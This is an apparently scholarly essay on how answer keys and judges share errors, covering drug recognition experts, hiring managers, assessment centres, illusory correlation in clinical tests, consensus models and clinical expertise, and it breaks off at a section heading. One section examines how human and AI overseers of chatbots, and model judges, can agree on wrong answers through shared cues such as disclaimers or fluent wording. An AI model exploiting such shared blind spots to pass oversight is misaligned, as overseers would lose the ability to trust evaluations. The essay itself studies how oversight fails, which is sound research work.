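The distinction matters because traces of some drugs remain in the body for days after their effects end. In about a quarter of the cases where Compton's laboratory found marijuana, the blood contained less than one nanogram per millilitre, an amount Compton called extremely small.

The officers also influenced which tests the laboratory ran. In the Arizona study, the laboratory looked for certain drugs only if the officer had named them. In both field studies, the laboratory usually did not test drivers whom the officers cleared, so if an officer wrongly cleared a drugged driver, the mistake would rarely be discovered.

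An officer could predict a drug correctly without recognizing its effects, for example because the driver had just admitted to smoking marijuana. The Arizona officers made 682 predictions and recorded 434 confessions. If they named a drug every time a driver admitted taking one, 64% of their predictions followed a confession. Including the searches that turned up drugs raises the figure to at most 80%.

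Lenient scoring improved the results further. Compton counted a prediction as correct if the laboratory found any drug other than alcohol, even when the officer had named a different type. Adler counted a decision as supported if the laboratory found one predicted drug, even when the officer had also named a wrong drug and missed another. According to Kane, the Arizona officers correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for only 43% of drivers.

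Compton's 94% would be uninformative even without contamination. His calculation covered 173 drivers, all of whom other officers had already arrested on suspicion of being impaired by drugs, and 162 of them had drugs in their blood. The drug recognition experts said yes to every driver, so they were right 94% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each driver would say yes to about 87 of them, and about 81 of those would have drugs in their blood, which is also 94%.

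Kane assessed the studies alone, and the charge of incorporation bias applies to impairment, not to the presence of a drug. Officers in the field studies gave their opinions before the laboratory results came back, and Bigelow's team knew who had taken what because it had handed out the drugs. But Bigelow's officers had an easier task than police on the road, because they knew in advance which types of drug to expect and the headline figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. The critique shows that the studies could not measure how often drug recognition experts mistake a clumsy or unwell driver for a drugged one, which is the error that matters most to an innocent defendant, but it does not show that the experts are bad at their job.

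### Managers who rate the people they hired

In many workplaces, the evidence that a manager hired well is the manager's own later opinion of the person hired. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, describe an early classroom experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) on how this affects ratings. Participants played the vice-president of a retail company and promoted one of three fictitious candidates to run a store. They then received figures suggesting that the new store manager was doing badly. Other participants saw the same figures but were told that a predecessor had made the choice. Those who had made the choice recommended bigger pay rises, saw more potential in the store manager and forecast higher sales.

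Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors in a large public organization. They gave higher ratings to employees whose hiring they had supported than to employees they had no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to employees hired against their advice, although this effect was weaker. Anyone who used these ratings to judge the supervisors' hiring decisions would conclude that they had been right about both the people they wanted and those they opposed. Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' work, so the study could not rule out that the favoured employees really were better.

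Angelovski and colleagues added an independent measure in a laboratory experiment. Each participant playing a manager recommended one job candidate and ended up with that candidate, one they had passed over, and an employee who had been there from the start. All three answered two questions about a short business case, and the manager and three outside experts rated the answers. In all four versions of the experiment, the managers' ratings were biased compared with the experts', either too generous to the people they had recommended or too harsh on the people they had passed over. Giving managers a financial stake or first-hand experience of the task made them stricter with everyone, but the bias shifted from favouring the employee they had recommended to penalizing the one they had passed over.

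In three of the four versions, the employee who had been there from the start also favoured the manager's choice, despite having had no say in it. A second opinion is therefore a weak safeguard if the colleague giving it knows what the first person decided. The same bias could arise when a second rater checks labels while able to see the first rater's answers.

Personal feelings can also contaminate ratings. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) examined supervisors' ratings that served as the criterion for a hiring test. The supervisors rated new employees after one month and again after five. Their expectations about an employee's qualifications were related to the first ratings but not to the later ones, which suggests that first-hand experience replaced their initial assumptions. After five months, however,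 supervisors gave higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group, which they had not done after one month.

How much a supervisor liked an employee was very strongly associated with the ratings, even after Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for the employee's ability. When they statistically removed the influences they had studied, the hiring test predicted the ratings substantially less well. Part of the test's apparent success may therefore have come from predicting whom supervisors would favour. However, the adjustment could also remove some real differences in performance, since supervisors may like people because they work hard.

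### Assessment centres and promotion

A judge can also match a criterion without influencing it, by anticipating what the people who set it will decide. Psychologists have debated whether this happens in assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs spend a day or more on exercises such as group discussions and working through an in-tray. Assessors, who are often managers, watch the candidates and give each an overall rating. In *Assessment centers: Valid or merely prescient?* (1977), Klimoski and Strickland suggested that assessors know well what kind of person their organization tends to promote. A candidate of that kind would get a high rating now and a promotion later, whether or not they turned out to be a good manager.

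*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined the results of 50 studies. After statistical corrections, candidates' overall ratings correlated .53 with later ratings of their management potential but only .36 with later ratings of their job performance. One would expect this gap if assessors were good at guessing who would impress senior managers.

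The results for actual careers are less clear. The corrected correlation with promotions, pay and similar measures was .36, the same as for job performance. Before correction, it was .30 for careers and .25 for performance. The correction closed the gap partly because Gaugler and colleagues treated career records as perfectly reliable, so they raised only the performance figure to account for unreliability. They also cite two studies, Klimoski and Strickland (1981) and Turnage and Muchinsky (1984), in which assessment centres predicted candidates' progress but not their performance.

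Gaugler and colleagues found little support for the simplest explanation, that managers knew the assessment results when they later rated or promoted people. Studies in which managers could have known the results did not report higher correlations than the others. The average correlation was .39 in studies that gave candidates feedback and .43 in comparable studies that did not. Gaugler and colleagues could not rule out Klimoski and Strickland's subtler explanation, that assessors and senior managers share an idea of what a good manager looks like. Hiding the results would not change this shared idea.

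They also found that psychologists made better assessors than managers did, which seems to count against this explanation, since psychologists presumably know less about whom a company likes to promote. But the psychologists may have looked better only because researchers compared their judgments with criteria that were easier to predict. In all the studies in this comparison that used performance ratings, the assessors were managers, and performance ratings tended to produce low correlations anyway.

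McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 managers in law enforcement for four years. If an assessment centre measures real skills, a candidate's rating on a skill should be related to later ratings of the same skill at work. They found no relationship and saw this as support for Klimoski and Strickland. But with so few people and such a long interval, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

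Defenders of assessment centres can point out that overall ratings predict supervisors' ratings of performance as well as promotions. In *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson found a corrected correlation of .28 in newer studies covering 5,850 people. They suspect this is lower than the earlier figure of .36 because companies now screen out more of the weaker candidates beforehand, making the rest harder to tell apart.

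The raw correlation was only .17, and much of the increase to .28 came from the standard correction for unreliable supervisors, which used a reliability of .52. The correction also magnifies agreement from shared errors, such as a shared tendency to overrate confident talkers. A department's output or staff turnover would better test the two explanations, because these measures depend less on anyone's idea of what a good manager looks like.

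## Mistakes that overseers and answer keys have in common

An overseer can share an answer key's errors without any contact with the people who wrote it. Material that misleads most readers in the same way will mislead the overseer and the key's writer separately. For example, if both mistake a calm, well-organized reply for a safe one, both will approve the same dangerous advice.

### Drawings and inkblots

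The classic demonstration is a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman on the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws human figures and a clinician looks for signs of the patient's personality in them. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) describe the experiment in *Illusory Correlation*. Clinicians first listed the features of drawings that they associated with particular symptoms and traits. Their lists were strikingly similar, with 91% linking unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linking a large or emphasized head to intelligence. The test's manuals made similar claims, but research had not supported them. Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies of specific claims about the drawings had typically come out negative.

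The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had paired statements and drawings at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any particular symptom. When asked which features and symptoms had gone together, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, including one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness.

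Psychologists call it an illusory correlation when people report a link between two things that is absent, weaker than they think, or the reverse. The idea of a suspicious person brings watchful eyes to mind, and selective memory can strengthen the association, because people remember the suspicious patient who drew staring eyes and forget those who drew ordinary ones.

The clinicians could have learned these links from manuals or colleagues, but the students' answers show that someone with no experience of patients could reach the same beliefs from everyday associations alone. The clinicians' agreement was therefore no evidence that they were right, and a student scored against a key made from their opinions would have looked like a capable diagnostician.

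The Chapmans found the same pattern in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. They asked clinicians which responses indicated homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians named responses with an obvious verbal association, such as seeing women's clothing. Students named the same signs after studying materials in which the responses and the patients' characteristics were unrelated. In *Test results are what you think they are* (1982), the Chapmans suggested that clinicians who interpret such tests may project their own preconceptions onto the patient.

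Training does not necessarily help. In a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, which Watts and colleagues also describe, students looked for links between ten behaviours and the scales of a widely used personality questionnaire, in materials that contained no such links. Undergraduates reported links for six of the ten behaviours, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine. Some of the graduate students' beliefs may have been true of real patients, since people who score high on a depression scale often are sad, but the students reported them as if the materials had confirmed them.

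### Agreement as a sign of expertise

Agreement is still worth paying attention to. If two experts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so people who know a subject well should mostly agree about it. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, cite Einhorn (1974) among the researchers who proposed using consensus in place of correct answers. They also give the main objection, that people may agree on poor answers.

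Weiss and colleagues compared consensus with the truth in two tasks. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. The researchers ranked the participants by how close they came to the correct answer or the target, and again by how close they came to the group's average. The two rankings were very similar in both tasks. Consensus works well in arithmetic if high and low guesses largely cancel out. But if most of the students had rounded the numbers down before multiplying, the average would have been too low, and a student who did the same would have looked more accurate by that measure than one who got the answer right.

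Another measure needs neither an answer key nor a panel. Judges score well on it if they give different answers to different items and the same answer when an item is repeated. Participants' rankings on this measure correlated with their accuracy at .46 in arithmetic and .68 in golf. Such consistency is necessary for skill, but a clinician who always reads staring eyes as a sign of suspicion would also score well, even if that reading is wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly argue that astrologers can reason consistently and even eloquently without predicting anything.

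The most developed version of the argument is cultural consensus theory, from anthropology. Anthropologists often ask questions whose answers they do not know, such as what a community calls each of its crops. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement. They started from the premise that people who know a subject agree about it more than people who don't. For example, tennis players should give more similar answers to questions about tennis than non-players.

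In the basic model, a person knows the answers to a share D of the questions and guesses the rest. If there are L equally tempting options, the person is right on D + (1 − D)/L of the questions. Two people agree whenever both know the answer, and otherwise only by luck:

agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

With three people, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to work out D, the share of answers each person knows. Suppose they answer true-or-false questions and every pair agrees 68% of the time. The model estimates that each person knows 60% of the answers and, with lucky guesses, is right 80% of the time. It then reconstructs the answer key, giving more weight to people who seem to know more. Romney and colleagues report good results in familiar subjects with as few as four people.

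All of this depends on an assumption called local independence. Once the true answer is known, knowing one person's response must not help predict another's. Shared knowledge and luck must be the only reasons people agree.

A shared misleading cue breaks this assumption. Suppose three raters cannot tell safe chatbot replies from unsafe ones. Each rater separately picks a random 60% of the replies, answers "safe" if there is a disclaimer and "unsafe" if there isn't, and tosses a coin for the rest. Half of the safe replies and half of the unsafe ones have disclaimers, so every rater is right only 50% of the time. But each pair still agrees on 68% of the replies, so the model's estimate of each rater's accuracy is again 80%. The key it reconstructs records which replies have disclaimers.

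Adding more raters of the same kind would only increase the model's statistical confidence. Their answers look the same as those of people who know 60% of the truth, so no analysis of the answers alone could expose the mistake. Romney and colleagues say that the model does not apply when its assumptions fail. Some failures are easy to see, such as when people consistently contradict one another, but when everyone follows the same cue, they agree just as they would if they knew the answers.

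The value of expert agreement as evidence depends on the task and on where the experts get their ideas. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert forecasts whose outcomes were later known and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed.

### Wording and fluency

The material that AI raters judge contains such cues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both versions, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to establish how common such differences are in general.

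Wording harms an answer key most when it sways everyone in the same direction. If it raises some raters' scores and lowers others', averaging the panel's scores will cancel much of the effect. But if technical language makes most people think that a dangerous request is routine engineering, the panel and the overseer will both approve it. The reactor example shows that wording can sway an individual, but not that it sways raters in the same direction.

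Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. Consistency doesn't prove that the stricter raters were right, but an overseer's score could depend on which raters were on the panel.

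Rewording an item can expose an error even when nobody knows the truth. If a panel calls one version of a request harmful and an equivalent version safe, one of the two labels must be wrong. An overseer who agrees with the panel on both has made the same mistake. This check only catches errors that change with the wording, so it would miss the error if the panel wrongly called both versions safe.

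Fluent writing can mislead experts too. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* (Martini, Schluessel and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists in the care of older people rated 50 ChatGPT answers to common patient questions about conditions such as osteoporosis and dementia. The median accuracy rating was 4.32 out of 5. Martini and colleagues call this *perceived* accuracy because they did not check the answers against medical guidelines. They warn that fluent text tends to feel true, so experts may rate an answer highly despite subtle errors.

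The ratings would make a poor key for testing another rater, even though the answers may well have deserved their high marks. For the middle half of the answers, the experts' average was between 4.01 and 4.59. Someone who ticked "agree", worth 4 points, for every answer without reading it would have been within 0.6 points of the experts on that entire half. If fluency did hide errors from the experts, a new rater misled by the same fluency would match them, while one who spotted the errors would look too harsh.

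### Too little agreement to make a key

Sometimes people disagree too much to produce a usable answer key. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested AI systems that propose research questions in astronomy. The systems worked from papers published before a cutoff date, and judges then used later papers to decide whether scientists had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

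To check these labels, a non-expert author and a professional annotation team independently labelled the same 90 questions without knowing which system had produced each one or how the AI judges had labelled it. Their agreement was κ = 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time, depending on whether they were judging what had happened to the question or to the assumption behind it.

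If the professional team's labels were used as the key, the non-expert would score a little over 40%. The team would get the same score if the roles were swapped, and the labels alone do not show who was wrong. Mao concludes that the categories were at fault, because the instructions did not settle how much evidence makes a question "answered". The non-expert used that label more readily than the team did. The study does not show whether two professional astronomers would have agreed more, but it does show that independent later papers are not enough to make a reliable key if people cannot agree on how to read them.

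### Answer keys written by models

Mao also had five AI models label the 90 questions. The models agreed with the professional team about as well as the non-expert did, or slightly better (κ between 0.17 and 0.26). The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other far more than with either set of human labels (κ = 0.60), choosing the same label for 67 of the 90 questions.

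A person who copied every label from Claude Fable 5 would score 74% against a key written by GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Fable's agreement with the professional team was only κ = 0.21. The two models may make the same mistakes, or both may read the evidence better than the professionals did, which is a real possibility with models this capable. The labels cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct, because nobody knows the right answers.

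Models may also agree because they share a bias. The highest κ in the study, 0.71, was between two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which labeled a question as answered only 2 and 4 times in 90, compared with 25 times for GPT-4.1. Mao suggests that the two older models agreed because they shared a cautious default. An overseer who was equally reluctant to use the label would have matched them well without reading the evidence carefully.

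One of Mao's experiments did have a known answer. GPT-4.1 judged each question again using papers retrieved for a different question, so it should have concluded that the papers did not address the one it was judging. It still reported that the papers engaged with the question to some extent in 18 of 90 cases, compared with 67 when it had the right papers. The mismatched papers were also about astronomy, and a person in a hurry could be misled by the same superficial resemblance.

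Model judges are common in research on AI-generated ideas, where correct answers are scarce. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system for proposing research projects on Qwen3.6-27B and used the same model to grade the proposals. They acknowledge that model judges can favour their own output or reward style, and they checked their metrics with cross-evaluation and manual annotation. Their system beat the strongest open-source rival that also ran on Qwen3.6-27B by 14.0%, and a bias towards Qwen's writing would have helped both systems. Such a bias would matter more for the system's leads of 5.9% and 5.1% over research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, although the results do not show that the judge was biased in this way.

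A second judge is a natural precaution. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system for generating research ideas led its rivals on several criteria under two independent model judges. But judges that work separately can still make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the judges agree more often, so they look more reliable, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of two-option items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the items and are right on 94% of those. If they share 12 of the 20 errors that each makes per 100 items, they agree on 84% of the items but are right on only 86% of those.

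The same problem affects people who use an AI assistant while they judge. Suppose a model wrote an answer key that is 85% right, and an overseer is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the key's. Working alone, the overseer scores 78% against the key. The overseer then starts copying an assistant that runs on a similar model. The assistant is also right 85% of the time, and it makes 10 of the key's 15 errors per 100 items.

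| | Working alone | Copying the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Apparent accuracy | 78% | 90% |

The measured score rises by 12 points while the overseer's actual accuracy falls by 5. For a weaker overseer, who is right 70% of the time, copying would raise accuracy by 15 points but the score by 26. A study that scores AI assistance against a key from a similar model can therefore exaggerate a real benefit or report one that does not exist. This can happen without deliberate copying, since reading the assistant's explanation first may be enough to draw the overseer's attention to the cues that misled the model behind the key.

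### When agreement is the goal

For some questions, the correct answer is whatever people think. If a company wants to know whether teenagers in Leeds would find a joke insulting, those teenagers' opinions are the answer. Romney and colleagues use "correct" in this sense, for the answer that a culture gives. They applied their method to how people in Guatemala classify diseases. Such a study can establish whether a community regards an illness as contagious, but not whether the illness spreads from person to person.

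When the goal is to represent a group's norms or preferences, a high score is evidence that an overseer can predict that group's judgments. If the score rises after training, the overseer has probably become better at predicting them. This skill is useful to anyone who applies a community's standards to a chatbot. By the same measure, the Chapmans' students were good at predicting what clinicians believed about drawings, although they knew nothing about what the drawings revealed.

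Even this limited claim holds only if the group has a view and the panel represents it. One rater in research by Ghafouri and colleagues saw the same exchange three times, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a friendly greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. That rater had no stable preference for an overseer to match. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that raters can understand "helpful" differently. One person may want information and another emotional support, so an average of their ratings may not represent what either of them wants.

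Agreement with the panel whose ratings form the answer key does not show that an overseer can recognize danger, unless separate evidence shows that the panel can. Many harm ratings cover both offense and danger. For example, a reply might tell a cruel joke about a user's illness and then recommend a dose of medicine. A suitable panel can decide whether the joke is offensive, but its opinion does not affect whether the dose is safe.

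## Clinical experience measured by opinion and by outcome

If experience mainly teaches clinicians what their colleagues believe, experienced clinicians should outperform beginners by more when researchers score them against colleagues' opinions than against patient outcomes. Large reviews find that experience adds little to accuracy, but they do not show that scoring by opinion makes experience look more valuable. Few studies have scored the same clinicians both ways. One that did fits this prediction but is small, and another study suggests the opposite.

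### A small average gain

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies that related the experience of 4,607 clinicians to the accuracy of their judgments. The judgments included diagnoses, prognoses, treatment choices and personality assessments. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (d = .12). This means a typical experienced clinician is more accurate than about 55% of less experienced ones, compared with 50% if experience made no difference.

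Spengler and colleagues describe this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. A common conversion turns a d of .12 into success rates of 47% and 53%, a relative increase of 13% but a difference of only 6 percentage points.

Researchers had tended to conclude that experience made no difference, but their studies were too small to detect an effect this small. The 75 studies averaged 61 clinicians each, and a study would need about 1,100 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of .12. A conference presentation, *Experience in Clinical Judgment* (2014), extended the search to research from 1997 to 2010. It covered 6,685 clinicians and found a d of .16, with a margin of error from .05 to .26.

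Spengler and colleagues found that the effect held up across the moderators they tested, which are study features that might make the effect larger or smaller. We can still learn little from the average about opinion and outcome as criteria. Researchers can compare a prognosis with the patient's later condition, but they usually have to compare a choice of treatment with somebody's opinion of the best one. Errors in those opinions could have pushed the average up or down, depending on whether experienced clinicians shared them. But the average is so small that scoring by opinion cannot have created large gains across the whole literature unless experience made clinicians less accurate by other measures.

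The gain early in a career may also be larger than the average suggests. One of the largest effects in the collection, a d of 1.71, came from a 1988 study in which Lambert and Wertheimer compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a lot. Many studies instead compare professionals with graduate students, who already know the basics.

### What therapists can learn from practice

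Experience may add so little partly because clinicians often do not find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler argue that experience produces expertise only if people get prompt, accurate feedback. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the environment must also be predictable enough to learn from. A therapist whose patient stops coming may never know whether the patient recovered or gave up. If most of the therapist's feedback comes from colleagues, years of practice could improve agreement with colleagues without improving treatment.

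Psychologists disagree about whether psychotherapists become experts, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as expertise. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* and thought it reasonable to call psychotherapy a profession without expertise. One of them, James Lichtenberg, told Medical Xpress (2014) that some therapists are good but have patients who tend not to get better. In *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2015), the team clarified that its claim was about time in the profession. It had found no support for the belief that therapists make better decisions or get better results as they gain experience.

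Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017), in *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, replied that the evidence was missing because researchers had defined expertise badly. They proposed several criteria, including clients' outcomes, the quality of the therapist's performance, and experience. Outcomes alone may not be enough, because a client's recovery also depends on the illness and on life outside therapy. But if experience counts as a sign of expertise, experienced therapists will look more expert whether or not they have learned anything.

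### Accuracy in the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps show what experience might change. In the model, a person's judgment and the criterion both depend on cues in the environment, and the judgment is accurate to the extent that both depend on the cues in the same way (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008, *Determinants of linear judgment*).

In one study by Einhorn, three pathologists looked at 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe each case was. Einhorn compared their judgments with the number of months the patients lived. A researcher can write one equation that predicts the pathologist's judgments from features of the slide and another that predicts survival from the same features. The pathologist's accuracy, measured as a correlation, is then approximately:

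accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, and shows how closely the pathologist's weighting of the features matches their actual relation to survival. Rₑ is how well the features predict survival, and Rₛ is how consistently the pathologist follows the first equation. If G is .8, Rₑ is .7 and Rₛ is .8, accuracy is their product, about .45. The full formula adds a term, usually small, for knowledge that the equations miss. In Einhorn's study, the pathologists' judgments had almost no correlation with survival.

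When the criterion is another doctor's opinion, the second equation describes that doctor's habits. A pathologist with the same habits gets a high G, which would count as knowledge, even if the features they both rely on have only an illusory correlation with the disease.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies from medicine, business, education, psychology and other fields. The average correlation between judgment and criterion was .39, or .45 after corrections for measurement error and other flaws. Students did slightly better than experts before correction (.40 against .37) and slightly worse after it (.46 against .47). The order changed partly because the correlation for medical judgments, all made by experts, rose from .40 to .53.

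These averages do not show that experience is useless. Experts applied their own rules more consistently than students did (.83 against .71), but the cues in the experts' tasks predicted the criterion less well (.68 against .77). A highly skilled forecaster of next year's stock returns can be less accurate than a student with an easier task.

Kaufmann and colleagues list each study's criterion, so accuracy measured against opinions can be compared with accuracy measured against objective facts. Weighted by the number of judges, average accuracy was almost the same, at .39 against opinions and .40 against facts. The table separates experts from students, which gives a more suggestive result. It leaves out tasks that used test scores as the criterion and one study that included both groups.

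| Criterion | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | .55 | .31 |
| Objective facts | .34 | .43 |

Experts score higher than students when the criterion is opinion and lower when it is fact. Experience may teach people to agree with each other, but the pattern may also come entirely from the tasks, because the two groups did different work. The experts in the top row were physicians who judged how severe a patient's heart failure was or whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Most of the students in that row watched videos of debates and judged the rapport between the debaters, whose own reports served as the key. In the bottom row, some students estimated company share prices, with an accuracy of .84, while some experts predicted which psychiatric patients would become violent, with an accuracy of only .12 to .18.

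Only one study in the collection tested experts and students on the same tasks, and it had just two experts and two students, all forecasting the weather. Two separate studies of violence come close to a direct comparison. In both, participants read about 40 male psychiatric patients and used 19 cues to predict violence in the first week after admission. The judgments of 30 psychologists and psychiatrists correlated .12 with actual violence, and those of 14 lay people correlated .24. With so few patients, the difference in the lay people's favor could easily be due to chance, but the professionals' training gave them no visible advantage.

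In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) measured how much accuracy rises when an equation that imitates a judge replaces the judge, and they sorted the results by type of criterion. The equation is often more accurate because it always weighs the cues in the same way. The average rise was .08 for objective criteria, .07 for test scores and .03 for subjective criteria. The last figure comes from only four tasks, and its margin of error runs from −.19 to .25. These numbers measure the equation's advantage over people, so they do not show whether experienced people do better against one kind of criterion than another.

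### Nurses, needles and sensors

In the most direct comparison, researchers in kidney care scored the same people by expert opinion and by sensors. A dialysis machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. To connect a patient, a nurse or technician often puts needles into a fistula, a vein that a surgeon has joined to an artery. A needle that goes all the way through the vessel can cause pain and bruising and may make the vessel unusable.

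In *Measuring Cannulation Skills for Hemodialysis* (Liu, Bible and colleagues, 2021), 52 nurses and technicians each made 16 insertions on a simulator with artificial skin and four different vessels. One of four experienced nurse educators watched each participant and then rated that person's overall skill from 1 to 7. Sensors recorded where the needle went.

The sensor score for an insertion starts with efficiency, which is the share of time from the needle's entry to the end of the attempt with "flashback", the flow that shows the needle is in the vessel. The score then falls by a quarter of its value for each of these faults: more than one attempt, more than one piercing of the vessel wall, and no steady flashback at the end. A participant with flashback for 60% of the time and two piercings would score 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

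Years of experience correlated .17 with the educators' ratings and .01 with the sensor score. The ratings and the sensor score correlated .37 with each other, so the educators were responding to some of what the sensors measured. But they also rewarded something associated with experience that the sensors did not measure, since the correlation between experience and ratings is still about .18 when the sensor score is held constant.

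Experienced staff may look more skilled than they are. They may handle the needle confidently or talk like the educators, and an educator who knows that someone has done the job for twenty years may expect good work. Liu and colleagues do not report that the educators were unaware of the participants' experience. The educators watched in person, so they could see each participant's age and manner. One participant scored below 0.4 on most insertions but received the highest possible rating. Two others had similar average sensor scores, but different educators gave them a 5 and a 7.

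The ratings may also have captured real skill that the sensor score missed. Efficiency depends partly on when the participant says the insertion is finished. Suppose two nurses both get steady flashback three seconds after the needle enters. The nurse who stops two seconds later has an efficiency of 40%, while the one who stops seven seconds later has an efficiency of 70%, although they handled the needle identically. If experienced nurses tend to finish promptly, the score would understate their skill.

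The formula also doesn't directly penalize a single piercing of the vessel wall, although the clinical guidelines behind it treat any piercing as a fault. About 30% of insertions had exactly one piercing. The insertions were done on a simulator, with no patient to calm or hurt, and Liu and colleagues had not checked either measure against performance on real patients. They still conclude that the sensor score is the better measure.

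The difference between .17 and .01 may also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues calculated their margins of error from 813 insertions, but years of experience vary only between people. With about 50 people, the margin of error around .17 runs from roughly −.11 to .43. Single insertions are also noisier than an overall rating, which could lower the correlation with the sensor score, but averaging each person's 16 scores could raise the .01 to about .04 at most.

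The study illustrates well how experience could seem more valuable when raters judge performance than when an instrument measures it. A larger study, with raters who watched only video of the hands, would be needed to show that this happens.

### Doctors' years in practice

Choudhry and colleagues' *Systematic review* (2005) examined whether doctors who have practised for longer provide better care. Most of its 62 evaluations pointed the other way:

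| Performance as years in practice or age increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Declined on all measures | 32 |
| Declined on some measures, no link on others | 13 |
| Rose at first, then declined | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| Improved on some measures, no link on others | 1 |
| Improved on all measures | 1 |

According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the measures were medical knowledge, adherence to standards for diagnosis and prevention, adherence to standards for treatment, and patients' health. These differed too much for the researchers to combine them into one average. The results did not change substantially when the researchers looked only at studies with the most objective measures. Among the large reviews, this comparison comes closest to directly testing whether the quality of the criterion matters.

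The review also shows that scoring by opinion does not necessarily favour experienced doctors. A treatment standard is an answer key that experts agree on and revise over time. A doctor who still follows the 1975 standards agrees with an older panel and will lose marks against the current one, whether or not the new standard is better for patients. *Does practice make perfect*, a commentary on the review, reports that Choudhry and colleagues considered whether differences between guidelines explained their results, but that the data did not support this explanation.

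The commentary also raises the possibility that experience has benefits that none of the studies measured, although it notes that the measures covered a wide range. For example, a doctor might get better at noticing when a patient is hiding something. Years since graduation are a rough measure of experience, because they also reflect the doctor's age and what medical schools taught when the doctor trained.

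### Psychopathy scores and later crimes

In a study of sexual offenders in Texas, experience looked more valuable when it was measured against an outcome. Boccaccini, Rufino and colleagues (2017) examined scores on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which American courts often hear about when assessing how dangerous someone is. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Clinical Experience May Affect The Predictive Validity of the PCL-R* describes the results. Two graduate students scored 80 offenders from their files. At least one licensed clinician had already scored each offender for the state, using the file and an interview.

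The students agreed closely with each other but only weakly or moderately with the clinicians. Yet only the clinicians' scores predicted which offenders would commit further crimes. If the researchers had used the students' shared view as the answer key, they would have marked the clinicians down for their predictive judgments.

Experience may not explain the clinicians' success, because they had interviewed the offenders and the students had not. Both students also had master's degrees, ample training on the checklist and several years of supervised clinical work, so they were not true beginners. The criterion may have favoured the clinicians too. Their scores were part of the state's own assessment, so officials who saw a high score could have watched that offender more closely and detected more offences. Nobody outside the research team had any reason to act on the students' scores.

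Boccaccini and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may know better what to look for. They cite an experiment in which students and psychologists questioned a computer-simulated patient that could give 203 different answers. More experienced participants asked more questions relevant to the diagnosis and diagnosed the patient more accurately. Most of the lens-model studies could not have detected this skill, because researchers gave every judge the same cues.

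## Training raters to agree with experts

The two graduate students in the Texas study agreed closely with each other, but their ratings did not predict new crimes. Many training programmes for raters aim for this kind of agreement. The most popular, frame-of-reference training, teaches raters a shared account of good and bad performance, and researchers usually test it by comparing trainees' ratings with experts' ratings. Trainees' ratings generally move closer to the experts'. Whether trainees also get better at recognizing good and bad work depends on whether the experts are right, and the few studies with a more factual test give mixed results.

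### How the training works

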